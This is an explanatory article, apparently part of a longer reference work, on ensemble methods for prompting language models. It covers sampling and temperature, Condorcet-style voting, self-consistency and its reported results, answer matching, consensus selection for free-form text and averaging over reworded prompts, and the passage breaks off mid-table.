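# Ensemble methods for prompting language models: self-consistency, prompt averaging and mutual-information prompt selection

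## How prompts, sampling and voting work

Ensemble methods for prompting draw several answers from a language model, or put the same question to it in several ways, and turn the results into one answer. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People use it by writing a prompt, which the model continues. The answer may change if they reword the prompt or run the same prompt again with some randomness allowed.

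Statisticians have long handled unreliable predictors by using an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several predictors of the same thing into one. In prompting, the predictors can be several prompts or several runs of one prompt. The best-known method of this kind, self-consistency, samples several worked solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent final answer. A related family of methods tries many prompts and keeps only one, sometimes without knowing the correct answer to any question.

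### From a prompt to an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the tokens of the output. The probability of a whole output is then a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the usual form, in which uᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting named the temperature:

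P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature shifts probability toward the top token, which rises to about 87%. At a temperature of 2, the top token falls to about 51% and the weakest rises to about 19%.

A decoding method chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt leads to the same output each time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. The temperature controls how varied the draws are, and as it approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

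Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations each have probability 0.5; after B, one continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an output with probability 0.30, while the best output starting with B has probability 0.36.

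Users cannot always set the temperature, top-k or top-p. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejects any value for these settings, so the study had to use the provider's default sampling. A method that calls for forty samples at a temperature of 0.7 cannot be run as written on such a model.

### Templates, worked examples and reasoning chains

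Researchers usually write one prompt template, a fixed wording with a slot, and insert each question or text into the slot. In *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2021) give the example of a film review, "I love this movie", inserted into a template that continues "Overall, it was a ___ movie." The model gives a probability to each word that might fill the blank, such as "excellent", "good" or "horrible". A mapping then turns the word that fills the blank into a label, so that "excellent" and "fabulous" can both count as very positive.

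A template may also contain worked examples, which are questions paired with their answers. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal prompt of this kind, in which the line "Night: Noche" is followed by "Morning:". The prompt doesn't mention Spanish or translation, so the model has to infer the task from the single example.

A reasoning chain is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. A prompt can elicit one by including worked examples that show their steps or by adding an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". To average 2, 4 and 9, a model would then write out the sum, 15, and divide it by three before stating 5. Chains matter for ensembles because their length gives sampling many places to branch, so two chains may share hardly any sentences and still reach the same answer.

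A person or program must then extract the final answer from the generated text. Schulhoff and colleagues treat this extraction as a separate part of the design, and the vote depends on it. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, three chains for a coin-flip problem end in 3/8, 0.375 and 1/3. A program that compares these answers as text counts one vote for each. If it first converts the fractions to decimals, it counts two votes for the right answer and one for a wrong one.

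### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on accuracy. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next. They tried 30 separators, including the comma and the hash sign, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign, but its mean over all the separators was 69%, so the low figure is an outlier. Larger models are not necessarily less sensitive to the separator, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a wider spread than the 8-billion one on a test of common-sense questions.

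The order of the parts of a prompt also affects accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) separated the instruction from the answer request, putting the instruction before the input and the request after it. They tested five small open models on two single-sentence classification tasks, and accuracy fell in all ten combinations, by 6 to 47 points. The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-3B sorting news items into four topics, from 75% to 28%, barely above guessing. The same change had almost no effect on two reasoning benchmarks. They suggest that a lone sentence separated from its instruction could be read as text to classify or text to continue, but they did not test this explanation.

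Older studies also found that accuracy can depend heavily on how a prompt is arranged. *Order Matters* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues in which accuracy ranged from near chance to near the state of the art, depending on the order of the same worked examples. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites Sclar and colleagues, who found a gap of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

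Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring accounts for much of the variation in accuracy across prompt templates. They ran seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks and scored most of the results twice, once with the usual mechanical rules and once with a second language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the mechanical rules ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with half a point when the second model judged the answers. Human annotators then checked a sample, and for 73% of the questions all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong.

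Karmakar and Chatterjee had the same problem in their own pipeline. In one prompt, they asked models to reason before answering, but their scorer looked for the answer letter at the start of the output or of its last line. Measured accuracy fell below 20% for every model. Changing only the scorer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Hua and colleagues make a good case for doubting the most dramatic figures in this literature, but some variation remains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 12 templates agreed on only 52% of the sampled questions, and people tend to use ensembles for hard questions. It makes sense to check the scorer before adding prompts, because if a model gives the right answer under every wording and the scorer misses it, a better scorer will fix the problem and extra prompts will waste money.

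### What averaging removes

Suppose several people estimate the same quantity, and each estimate equals the truth plus a shared bias b plus a personal error. The personal errors are independent, average out to zero and have variance σ², the mean squared distance from their centre. The average of n such estimates has variance σ²/n, and its expected squared error is

b² + σ²/n

If each estimate has a bias of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, a single estimate has an expected squared error of 125. Averaging 25 independent estimates reduces this to 29, and averaging a million reduces it to about 25, the square of the bias, which is the lower limit. The variance falls this quickly only because the estimates are independent. Averaging does not remove any error they share, just as it does not remove the bias.

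Answers such as "Paris" or "option C" can't be averaged, so one counts votes instead. The corresponding result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes two possible answers and an odd number of voters, each of whom is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Adding voters lowers that chance towards zero if p is below one half.

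If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. Those cases have probabilities of 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68.3%. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time.

| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
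|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 41 | about 90% | about 10% |

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the theorem by adding voters two at a time. Two newcomers can change the result only if the existing vote was as close as it could be. Either the right answer trailed by one and both newcomers are right, or it led by one and both are wrong. For n = 2m + 1 existing voters, the net gain from two more is

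C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. Only the last factor can be negative, and it changes sign at one half, which is the whole theorem in miniature. The formula also shows the returns shrinking. At 60%, going from one voter to three gains 4.8 points, going from three to five gains 3.5, and the next pair gains 2.8.

Majority voting is equivalent to averaging the votes, with a right vote counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1, and the majority is wrong only when the average falls below zero. If independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the average has a mean of 0.2 for any number of voters, but its standard deviation falls from 0.98 for one voter to 0.44 for five and 0.15 for 41. An average below zero therefore becomes rare as voters are added. If they are each right only 40% of the time, the spread narrows in the same way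 around −0.2, so adding voters makes the majority wrong more often.

When the theorem is applied to samples from one language model answering one question, p is the model's chance of being right on that question, which people sometimes confuse with its score on a whole benchmark. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on six questions in ten and 15% of the time on the other four, for an average of 60%. A vote over a great many samples gets the six right and the four wrong, so the score is still 60%.

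### More than two answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which helps the vote because the right answer can win with less than half the votes. "Majority vote" here means returning the most frequent answer (political scientists would say plurality). *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states that as the number of independent voters grows, the probability that the right answer wins approaches 1 if it is the single most probable answer, and 0 if some wrong answer is more probable.

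So a model that is right 40% of the time may do well or badly under voting, depending on how its wrong answers are distributed. If they are all the same, the majority of five votes is right 32% of the time, as in the table. If they split evenly among three alternatives and a coin toss settles ties, the figure is 51%. The difference comes from cases in which the right answer gets two of the five votes. It loses if the other three votes all go to one wrong answer, but wins or ties if they are split, as they often are when there are three wrong answers.

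How widely wrong answers scatter depends on the task. Arithmetic slips can produce many different totals, while a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Even on an open question, a tempting misreading can lead most of the wrong samples to the same answer. If that answer is more common than the correct one, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it.

### What to vary and what to do with the results

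Xiao and Zhu classify ensembles by what varies. The first kind runs different models on the same prompt. The second keeps the same model but changes the prompt, by paraphrasing the instruction, swapping or reordering the worked examples, or translating the whole prompt into another language. The third keeps both the model and the prompt fixed and samples the output repeatedly, as self-consistency does.

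Repeated sampling, rewording the prompt and using different models each address a different kind of error. Repeated sampling averages out random variation between answers but keeps any bias from the prompt's wording, since every sample comes from the same prompt. Rewording can average out that bias too, but not a falsehood that the model would output under any wording. Reducing that error requires a different model, preferably one that did not learn the same falsehood. Xiao and Zhu caution that a strong model's outputs may differ little between similar prompts, in which case rewording has only a modest benefit.

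With a set of candidates in hand, there are two things to do, combine them or select one. Combining covers votes and also averages of probabilities. For a question q and templates t₁ to t_K, a weighted average is

P(y | q) = w₁ P(y | q, t₁) + … + w_K P(y | q, t_K)

with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give the plain average. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives selection, which is therefore an ensemble with all its weight on one member. Selection can also work on outputs, one question at a time. In best-of-N sampling, a separate scoring model rates N outputs and the highest-rated one becomes the answer.

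After an initial comparison, selecting a single template takes only one run per question, whereas combining ten templates takes ten. But selection loses the chance for templates to correct one another's errors. Suppose three templates each answer two of three questions correctly, and each fails on a different question. The best single template scores 67%, while a majority vote scores 100%. If two of the templates fail on the same question, however, the vote fails there too, and the third template, if it is right on that question, does at least as well alone as the vote.

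Sadrieh offers some evidence that the best template varies from one example to the next. Across four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst on every example. The interaction between template and example, where a wording helps on one example and hurts on another, made up 54% of the variability on individual examples, and more than 70% on two of the language-understanding tests. This favours combining templates, or at least choosing one for each question, over using a single template for the whole task.

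Prompt selection also needs a score for ranking the prompts. If correct answers are available for a sample of questions, the score can be accuracy. Otherwise, it must be computed from the model's outputs alone. One option is mutual information, which measures how strongly the output depends on the input.

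## Self-consistency: a vote over sampled reasoning chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in March 2022 to improve accuracy on reasoning problems. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, they sampled many reasoning chains for each question and took a majority vote over the final answers.

Before self-consistency, researchers usually prompted a model with worked examples and greedily decoded a single reasoning chain, so one mistake in that chain could make the answer wrong. In a problem from the paper, Sam has 10 socks, throws away 3 and buys 36. In the greedy chain, the model set up the correct expression, 10 + 36 − 3, but calculated it as 41. Two sampled chains each reached the correct answer, 43.

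### The vote and what it estimates

Self-consistency has three steps. First, the user gives the model a prompt that elicits a reasoning chain. Second, the model generates m outputs by sampling, in place of the single greedy one. Third, a program extracts the final answer from each output and returns the most frequent:

answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of the i-th output. The term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore counts the votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes. Extracting the final answer was easy in the 2022 experiments because the worked examples all ended with "The answer is", and the models mostly copied the format.

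Another of the paper's problems concerns a 60-mile bicycle trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, subtracted only the first 20 miles from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached 25, which counts as two votes for that answer. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

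The vote has a simple reading in terms of probability. Write x for the prompt with its question, r for a reasoning chain and a for a final answer. The probability that the model ends at a, by whatever route, is a sum over all the chains that lead there:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r, a | x)

Statisticians call this marginalising, or summing out, the chain. There are too many possible chains to list, but the share of sampled chains that end at the answer *a* estimates the sum.

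Suppose the most likely chain for the bicycle problem has probability 0.20 and ends at 40. Four other chains have probability 0.15 each and end at 25, and chains with various other answers make up the remaining 0.20. A method that looks for the most probable output returns 40. But the total probability of the chains ending at 25 is 0.60, compared with 0.20 for 40. In a vote over forty samples, the answer 25 would get 24 votes on average and the answer 40 would get 8. The answer 40 would win less than 1% of the time.

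*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) divides the error of such methods into estimation error and model error. With too few samples, the vote shares are a poor estimate of the model's probabilities. More samples fix that, but they don't help on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that correct chains, however varied, tend to agree on a final answer more than incorrect chains do. This is plausible for arithmetic, where mistakes tend to lead to different answers, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

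The vote also ignores the quality of the reasoning. One test question asks whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. A sampled chain gave populations of about 88,000 for the Georgia city and 95,000 for the one in New York, and correctly answered no. The chain counted as a full vote even though, as Wang and colleagues point out, neither figure is quite right.

### Results on the models of 2022

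Wang and colleagues tested UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion), an older and a newer version of GPT-3 (175 billion), and PaLM (540 billion), all without extra training. The arithmetic tests all used the same eight hand-written worked examples, and the common-sense tests used four to seven. They sampled at a temperature of 0.5 for UL2 and LaMDA and 0.7 for PaLM and GPT-3, and limited draws to the 40 most probable tokens on every model except GPT-3. Each vote used 40 samples, and each reported score is an average over 10 runs. The baseline was greedy decoding with the same prompt.

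| Test (accuracy in %, greedy → vote) | UL2-20B | LaMDA-137B | PaLM-540B | GPT-3, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 4.1 → 7.3 | 17.1 → 27.7 | 56.5 → 74.4 | 60.1 → 78.0 |
| SVAMP (reworked word problems) | 12.6 → 19.4 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 79.0 → 86.6 | 75.8 → 86.8 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 23.6 → 26.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 39.8 → 52.0 |
| MultiArith (multi-step arithmetic) | 10.7 → 15.0 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 96.2 → 100.0 |
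| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 53.3 → 54.9 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 73.4 → 79.8 |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 42.9 → 49.5 | 55.1 → 59.8 | 85.2 → 88.7 | 83.6 → 87.5 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.2 → 8.2 | 65.8 → 70.8 | 70.4 → 73.4 |
| Tracking four coin flips | 50.4 → 50.5 | 72.4 → 73.5 | 88.2 → 91.2 | 99.0 → 99.5 |

The gain of 17.9 points on GSM8K for PaLM-540B became the paper's best-known result. Voting removed about 41% of the model's errors, with no labelled data beyond the eight examples in the prompt. The best earlier score on GSM8K was 55%, from a GPT-3 trained on thousands of such problems and paired with a second large model that checked its solutions. PaLM already scored slightly higher than that with greedy decoding, so nearly all of its lead came from voting. Earlier specialised systems still had the best scores on two tests, a set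 of addition and subtraction problems and a set of common-sense questions.

UL2, the weakest model, gained only 3 to 7 points on the arithmetic tests. It produced no correct answers on the last-letter test, so voting could not help. LaMDA also gained nothing on that test. On the coin flips, UL2 scored about 50%, the same as guessing, and under Condorcet's theorem, adding voters who are right half the time does not make the majority more accurate.

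The gain from self-consistency seems to depend more on how often a model is right to begin with than on its size. Wang and colleagues describe the gains as growing with model size, but they list two versions of GPT-3 at the same size, and on GSM8K one gained 8.8 points from a baseline of 14.6% while the other gained 17.9 points from 60.1%. Voting helps on questions where the right answer is already the most common one but a single chain still often misses it. A weak model has few such questions, and so does a model that is already close to perfect accuracy, such as PaLM on MultiArith.

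### Counting votes and weighting them

Since the model assigns a probability to every chain, one could weight each vote by that probability instead of counting all votes equally. Wang and colleagues tried this with the raw probability of the output and with a version normalised for length. If the output has K tokens t₁ to t_K, the normalised weight is

exp( (1/K) × Σₖ log P(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) )

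which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For each kind of weight, they scored an answer either by the sum of its votes' weights or by their average.

| Rule, on PaLM-540B (accuracy in %) | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no vote | 56.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Plain majority vote | 74.4 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Sum of length-normalised weights | 74.1 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
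| Sum of raw weights | 59.9 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Average of raw weights | 56.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| Average of length-normalised weights | 22.1 | 40.5 | 52.1 |

The plain vote and the length-normalised sum perform almost equally well. Wang and colleagues found that the normalised probabilities were very close to one another, so adding them up is almost the same as counting votes. They infer that the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which solutions are correct, which would also explain why earlier researchers trained separate models to rank solutions.

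The raw weights do badly because a chain's raw probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If every token has probability 0.9, a chain of 50 tokens has a raw probability of about 0.005 and a chain of 100 tokens about 0.00003. The shorter chain would outweigh nearly 200 of the longer ones, although both have a normalised weight of 0.9. A few short chains can then decide the result regardless of the other samples.

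Raw weights also count a chain's probability twice, because a probable chain already turns up more often among the samples. Suppose one chain with probability 0.2 ends at 40, while sixteen chains with probability 0.02 each end at 25. The answer 25 has a total probability of 0.32 and wins an unweighted vote over many samples. With raw weights, the expected score per sample is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for 40 and 16 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0064 for 25, so the wrong answer, 40, wins. *Score × Decoder* (2026) makes the general point that a vote needs no reweighting when the samples already come from the distribution whose most common answer one wants.

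Averaging the weights ignores how many chains reach each answer. An answer that occurs once can beat one that occurs thirty times if its chain has a slightly higher weight than the average of the thirty. When the weights are nearly equal, the winner is close to arbitrary, which probably explains the 22.1% accuracy on GSM8K, far below greedy decoding. Later schemes weight chains by other signals, such as scores from a separate model.

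### Other ways to use the same computation

To test whether the gain came only from drawing forty samples, Wang and colleagues compared the vote with sample-and-rank, which draws the same number of samples and returns the answer from the most probable one. On the older GPT-3, sample-and-rank improved with more samples, but much less than the vote did. In the invented bicycle example above, sample-and-rank would return 40 as soon as the most probable chain appeared among the samples.

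"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also compares the vote with beam search, a decoding method that extends several of the most probable partial outputs at each step. On AQuA, UL2's accuracy with beam search fell from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten, while its accuracy with the vote rose from 19.7% with one sample to 25.3% with ten. The difference was less clear on MultiArith. Beam search scored 12.0% with five beams and 11.3% with ten, while the vote scored 11.3% with five samples and 12.3% with ten, with a standard deviation of about one point.

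The AQuA figures also show that a single random sample scored about four points lower than greedy decoding, so the first few votes only make up for that loss. Voting therefore gains less over greedy decoding than over a single sample, and reports of voting results do not all use the same baseline.

Voting over ten beams scored 21.2% on AQuA, worse than voting over ten samples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the beams. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) add in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that random samples give an unbiased estimate of each answer's probability, whereas a list of the most probable outputs does not. By the same argument, sampling would ideally use the model's unmodified probabilities, with a temperature of 1 and no tokens excluded. They note that Wang and colleagues did not test that setting, though their best results came from the settings nearest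 to it.

Wang and colleagues had little success voting over greedy answers from two or three models. PaLM with LaMDA scored 36.9% on GSM8K, against 56.5% for PaLM alone. They attribute this to the weaker model, but the number of voters matters just as much. With two voters every disagreement is a tie, and if ties are broken at random, the expected score is the average of the two models' accuracies, here 36.8%. This was therefore hardly a fair test of mixing models. Self-consistency also beat voting over reordered or rewritten prompts.

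### Harmful chains and flawed examples

Ye and Durrett found that on some language tasks, a prompt with worked reasoning led to lower accuracy than the same prompt with only answers. Wang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on PaLM-540B and also tested the vote over sampled reasoning chains. Three of the tests below require the model to judge whether one statement follows from another, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no factual questions.

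| Prompting method (accuracy in %) | e-SNLI | RTE | ANLI, round 1 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 85.8 | 84.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| Reasoning chain, greedy | 81.0 | 79.1 | 68.8 | 74.2 |
| Reasoning chains with a vote | 88.4 | 86.3 | 78.5 | 78.4 |

On e-SNLI and RTE, adding a reasoning chain lowered accuracy by about five points, and voting over sampled chains raised it by more than that. This suggests that the drop came largely from errors in individual chains, since an error common to most of the chains would have survived the vote. However, the vote had the advantage of forty samples, and Wang and colleagues did not report how the answer-only prompt would perform with a vote over forty samples.

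Another experiment replaced every number in the worked examples' reasoning with a random one but left the final answers unchanged, so that one example stated that 7 cars and 6 more make 5. LaMDA's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting over 40 samples scored 23.4% with the flawed prompt, well above greedy decoding with the correct prompt, and 27.7% with the correct prompt. Voting therefore raised accuracy with both prompts, but it did not make the choice of prompt matter less, since the flawed examples lowered accuracy by 4.3 points with voting and 2.2 points with greedy decoding.

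A second test shows the same pattern. With three hand-written sets of worked examples, PaLM's greedy accuracy on GSM8K was 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0%. The vote raised these to 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4%. The gain was large for every set, but the gap between the best and worst widened from 2.5 points to 4. This fits the theory, since repeated sampling does not remove a bias that comes from the prompt. Wang and colleagues call the method robust to imperfect prompts, which is fair if they mean it still helps.

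The form of the chain mattered more. When the examples contained only equations, voting raised LaMDA's accuracy from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that short chains leave less room for variety. When the prompt had no worked examples, only an instruction to reason step by step, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%. That gain of 26.2 points is larger than the gain with worked examples, and it brought the instruction-only prompt to within about five points of the best hand-written prompt.

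Changing the temperature or the limits on which tokens the model could draw had little effect on PaLM's results. Accuracy tended to be higher when a larger share of samples agreed with the winning answer, so agreement can serve as a rough signal of confidence.

### Matching the answers

A vote needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, such as 3/8 and 0.375 in the coin-flip example. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the usual solution for expressions such as 1/√3 and √3/3, a program that compares them symbolically. For code, one can run every sampled program on the same inputs and group the programs by output.

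Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, measured how much accuracy depends on this step. They computed the accuracy of a nine-sample vote over stored outputs from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a set of competition problems. When a mathematical checker read the answers, accuracy was 54.9%. When they accepted only an answer inside a final box, as the usual format requires, 36.5% of the same outputs had no usable answer and accuracy fell to 37.4%. They also found that accuracy can drop sharply if the program treats all unreadable outputs as one shared wrong answer. In one collection, where 22.6% of the outputs were unreadable, this choice changed accuracy by as much as 49 points.

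Gui and colleagues also show that knowing which samples were correct is not enough to predict the result of a vote. Suppose eight of 20 stored answers to a question are correct, and nine of the 20 are drawn at random for a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all the same, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. A matching rule that merges different wrong answers, or splits equivalent correct ones, can therefore reverse the result.

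### Votes over free-form text

Summaries, explanations and essays have no final answer to match, and two good ones rarely share a sentence. An older idea from statistics shows what could replace the exact match. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the candidate that is on average most similar to the other samples:

answer = argmax over candidates y′ of (1/n) × Σᵢ G(yᵢ, y′)

where y₁ to yₙ are the samples and G is any measure of similarity. Researchers had used it in speech recognition and machine translation since the 1990s and early 2000s. Bertsch and colleagues point out that self-consistency is the special case in which G is 1 if two final answers match and 0 otherwise. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) reads the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in the same way.

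The method works on text when G is graded. Bertsch and colleagues tried it on news summaries with a small model trained for the task. For G, they used ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between two texts. The chosen summaries had a ROUGE-1 score of 46.9 against human-written references, compared with 44.0 for greedy decoding. Using ROUGE-1 for both selection and evaluation favors the method, but the score on a second measure, based on meaning, also rose from 88.0 to 88.4.

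Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the samples into one new prompt and ask the model to choose the response most consistent with the rest, so no one has to define a similarity measure or write a parser. In one of their examples, the answer was a list of names, and no two sampled lists were identical. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often across the others.

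Tests of the method used eight samples and two 2023 models, Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The test sets included TruthfulQA, whose questions elicit common misconceptions, and GovReport, where the task is to summarize long government reports.

| Test and model | Greedy | Standard vote | Universal self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L (accuracy in %) | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
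| GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo (accuracy in %) | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Database queries, gpt-3.5-turbo (accuracy in %) | 42.4 | 45.6, by running the code | 45.5 |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L (truthful answers in %) | 62.1 | not applicable | 67.7 |
| TruthfulQA, gpt-3.5-turbo (truthful answers in %) | 79.8 | not applicable | 82.5 |
| GovReport, PaLM 2-L (ROUGE-1) | 38.8 | not applicable | 40.2 |

Where a standard vote was possible, the model's choice performed almost as well, and for code it did so without running any programs. Gains on free text ranged from 1.4 points on GovReport to 5.6 on TruthfulQA with PaLM 2-L, the largest gain in the table. On a second summarization test, based on television scripts, word overlap rose but the score for similarity in meaning fell slightly.

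Asking the model to pick the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised the GovReport score further, from 40.2 to 42.4. Detail was therefore a better criterion than consistency for choosing summaries, though word overlap with a long reference may reward detail even when it doesn't improve the summary.

Universal self-consistency scales less well than counting votes, because all the samples have to fit into one prompt and the model has to keep track of them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of samples rose from eight to 16. The method also adds a model call and doesn't produce vote shares, so the user can't see how much the samples agree. It can also miss a truthful response that is among the samples. On TruthfulQA, at least one of PaLM 2-L's eight responses was truthful for 93.8% of the questions, a measure known as coverage, but the method selected a truthful one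 for 67.7%.

Choosing a whole response also means keeping its mistakes. Two methods instead combine parts of several responses. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) splits every sample into sentences, groups similar sentences, keeps the groups that recur across samples and merges them into a new answer. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) has the model itself merge the segments that the samples agree on. This method is again limited by how much text fits into a prompt. Both can produce a more complete answer than any single sample.

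Other methods measure how similar the samples are instead of asking the model to judge them. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, embed all the samples, group them into clusters and return the sample nearest the centre of the largest cluster. *ModeX* (2026) similarly uses a graph that links similar texts, and needs no additional model.

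Ontalvilla and colleagues could use up to 256 samples because their method doesn't have to fit them into a prompt. On a test of programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 66.0% with one sample to 70.1% with 256. Universal self-consistency did better with few samples, scoring 70.0% with eight, but fell to 67.5% with 128. For news summaries, the gain from using 256 samples was less than one ROUGE point.

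They also tested their method on mathematics, where it can be compared with an exact vote. With 256 samples, Llama's accuracy was 63.9% when they clustered whole solutions, 69.2% when they clustered only the final answers, and 71.9% with an exact vote. Embeddings of whole solutions reflect differences in wording and method that have nothing to do with the answer. So when answers can be extracted, it is better to count them directly.

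Clustering assumes that the samples form clusters. Ontalvilla and colleagues report that taking the sample nearest the centre of all the samples works almost as well. Their figures support this for Llama, where both methods scored 63.9%, but for Qwen3-8B the simpler rule scored 85.3% and clustering 89.9%.

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, argue that voting helps little on free text because the sampled answers are too similar. They drew up to 64 answers per prompt from three models with two to three billion parameters, grouped the answers by meaning, and chose one from the largest group. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 10 to 29 points on a set of 50 problems, and by 8.5 points for one of the models on a set of 200. On open-ended prompts, the gain was at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by another model. Nearly all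 the answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one group, so it made little difference which one the vote returned.

A larger model from the same family, with seven billion parameters, gave equally uniform answers. The three-billion-parameter model gave varied answers before instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore suspect that the tuning, rather than the model's size, makes the answers uniform. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem, because it lowered the quality of the answers by more than the vote could recover, for a net loss of 0.64 points.

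## Ensembles over reworded prompts

Self-consistency samples several outputs from one prompt. Researchers had earlier tried asking the same question in several wordings, on models too small to write a reasoning chain. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this method to find out how many facts a model had learned, since any single wording may miss some of them. For "DirectX is developed by ___", the top guess from BERT, a Google model from 2018, was Intel. For "DirectX is created by ___", it was Microsoft, the right answer.

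### Averaging probabilities

Jiang and colleagues tested 41 relations, such as religion and record label, with up to 1,000 facts for each. Every answer was a single token, so the model had only one blank to fill. They collected up to 40 templates per relation, either by extracting the phrases that link two names in Wikipedia sentences or by translating a template into German and back. They then ranked the templates by accuracy on a separate set of known facts and averaged the log probabilities from the best K:

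s(y) = (1/K) × [log P(y | q, t₁) + … + log P(y | q, t_K)]

A softmax turns these scores back into probabilities. A second version replaces the equal weights of 1/K with weights learned separately for each relation to maximize the probability of the correct answers to the known facts. Unlike self-consistency, both versions need labelled facts.

| Prompts used (accuracy in %, best candidate pool for each row) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
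|---|---|---|
| One hand-written template per relation | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template per relation | 34.1 | 39.4 |
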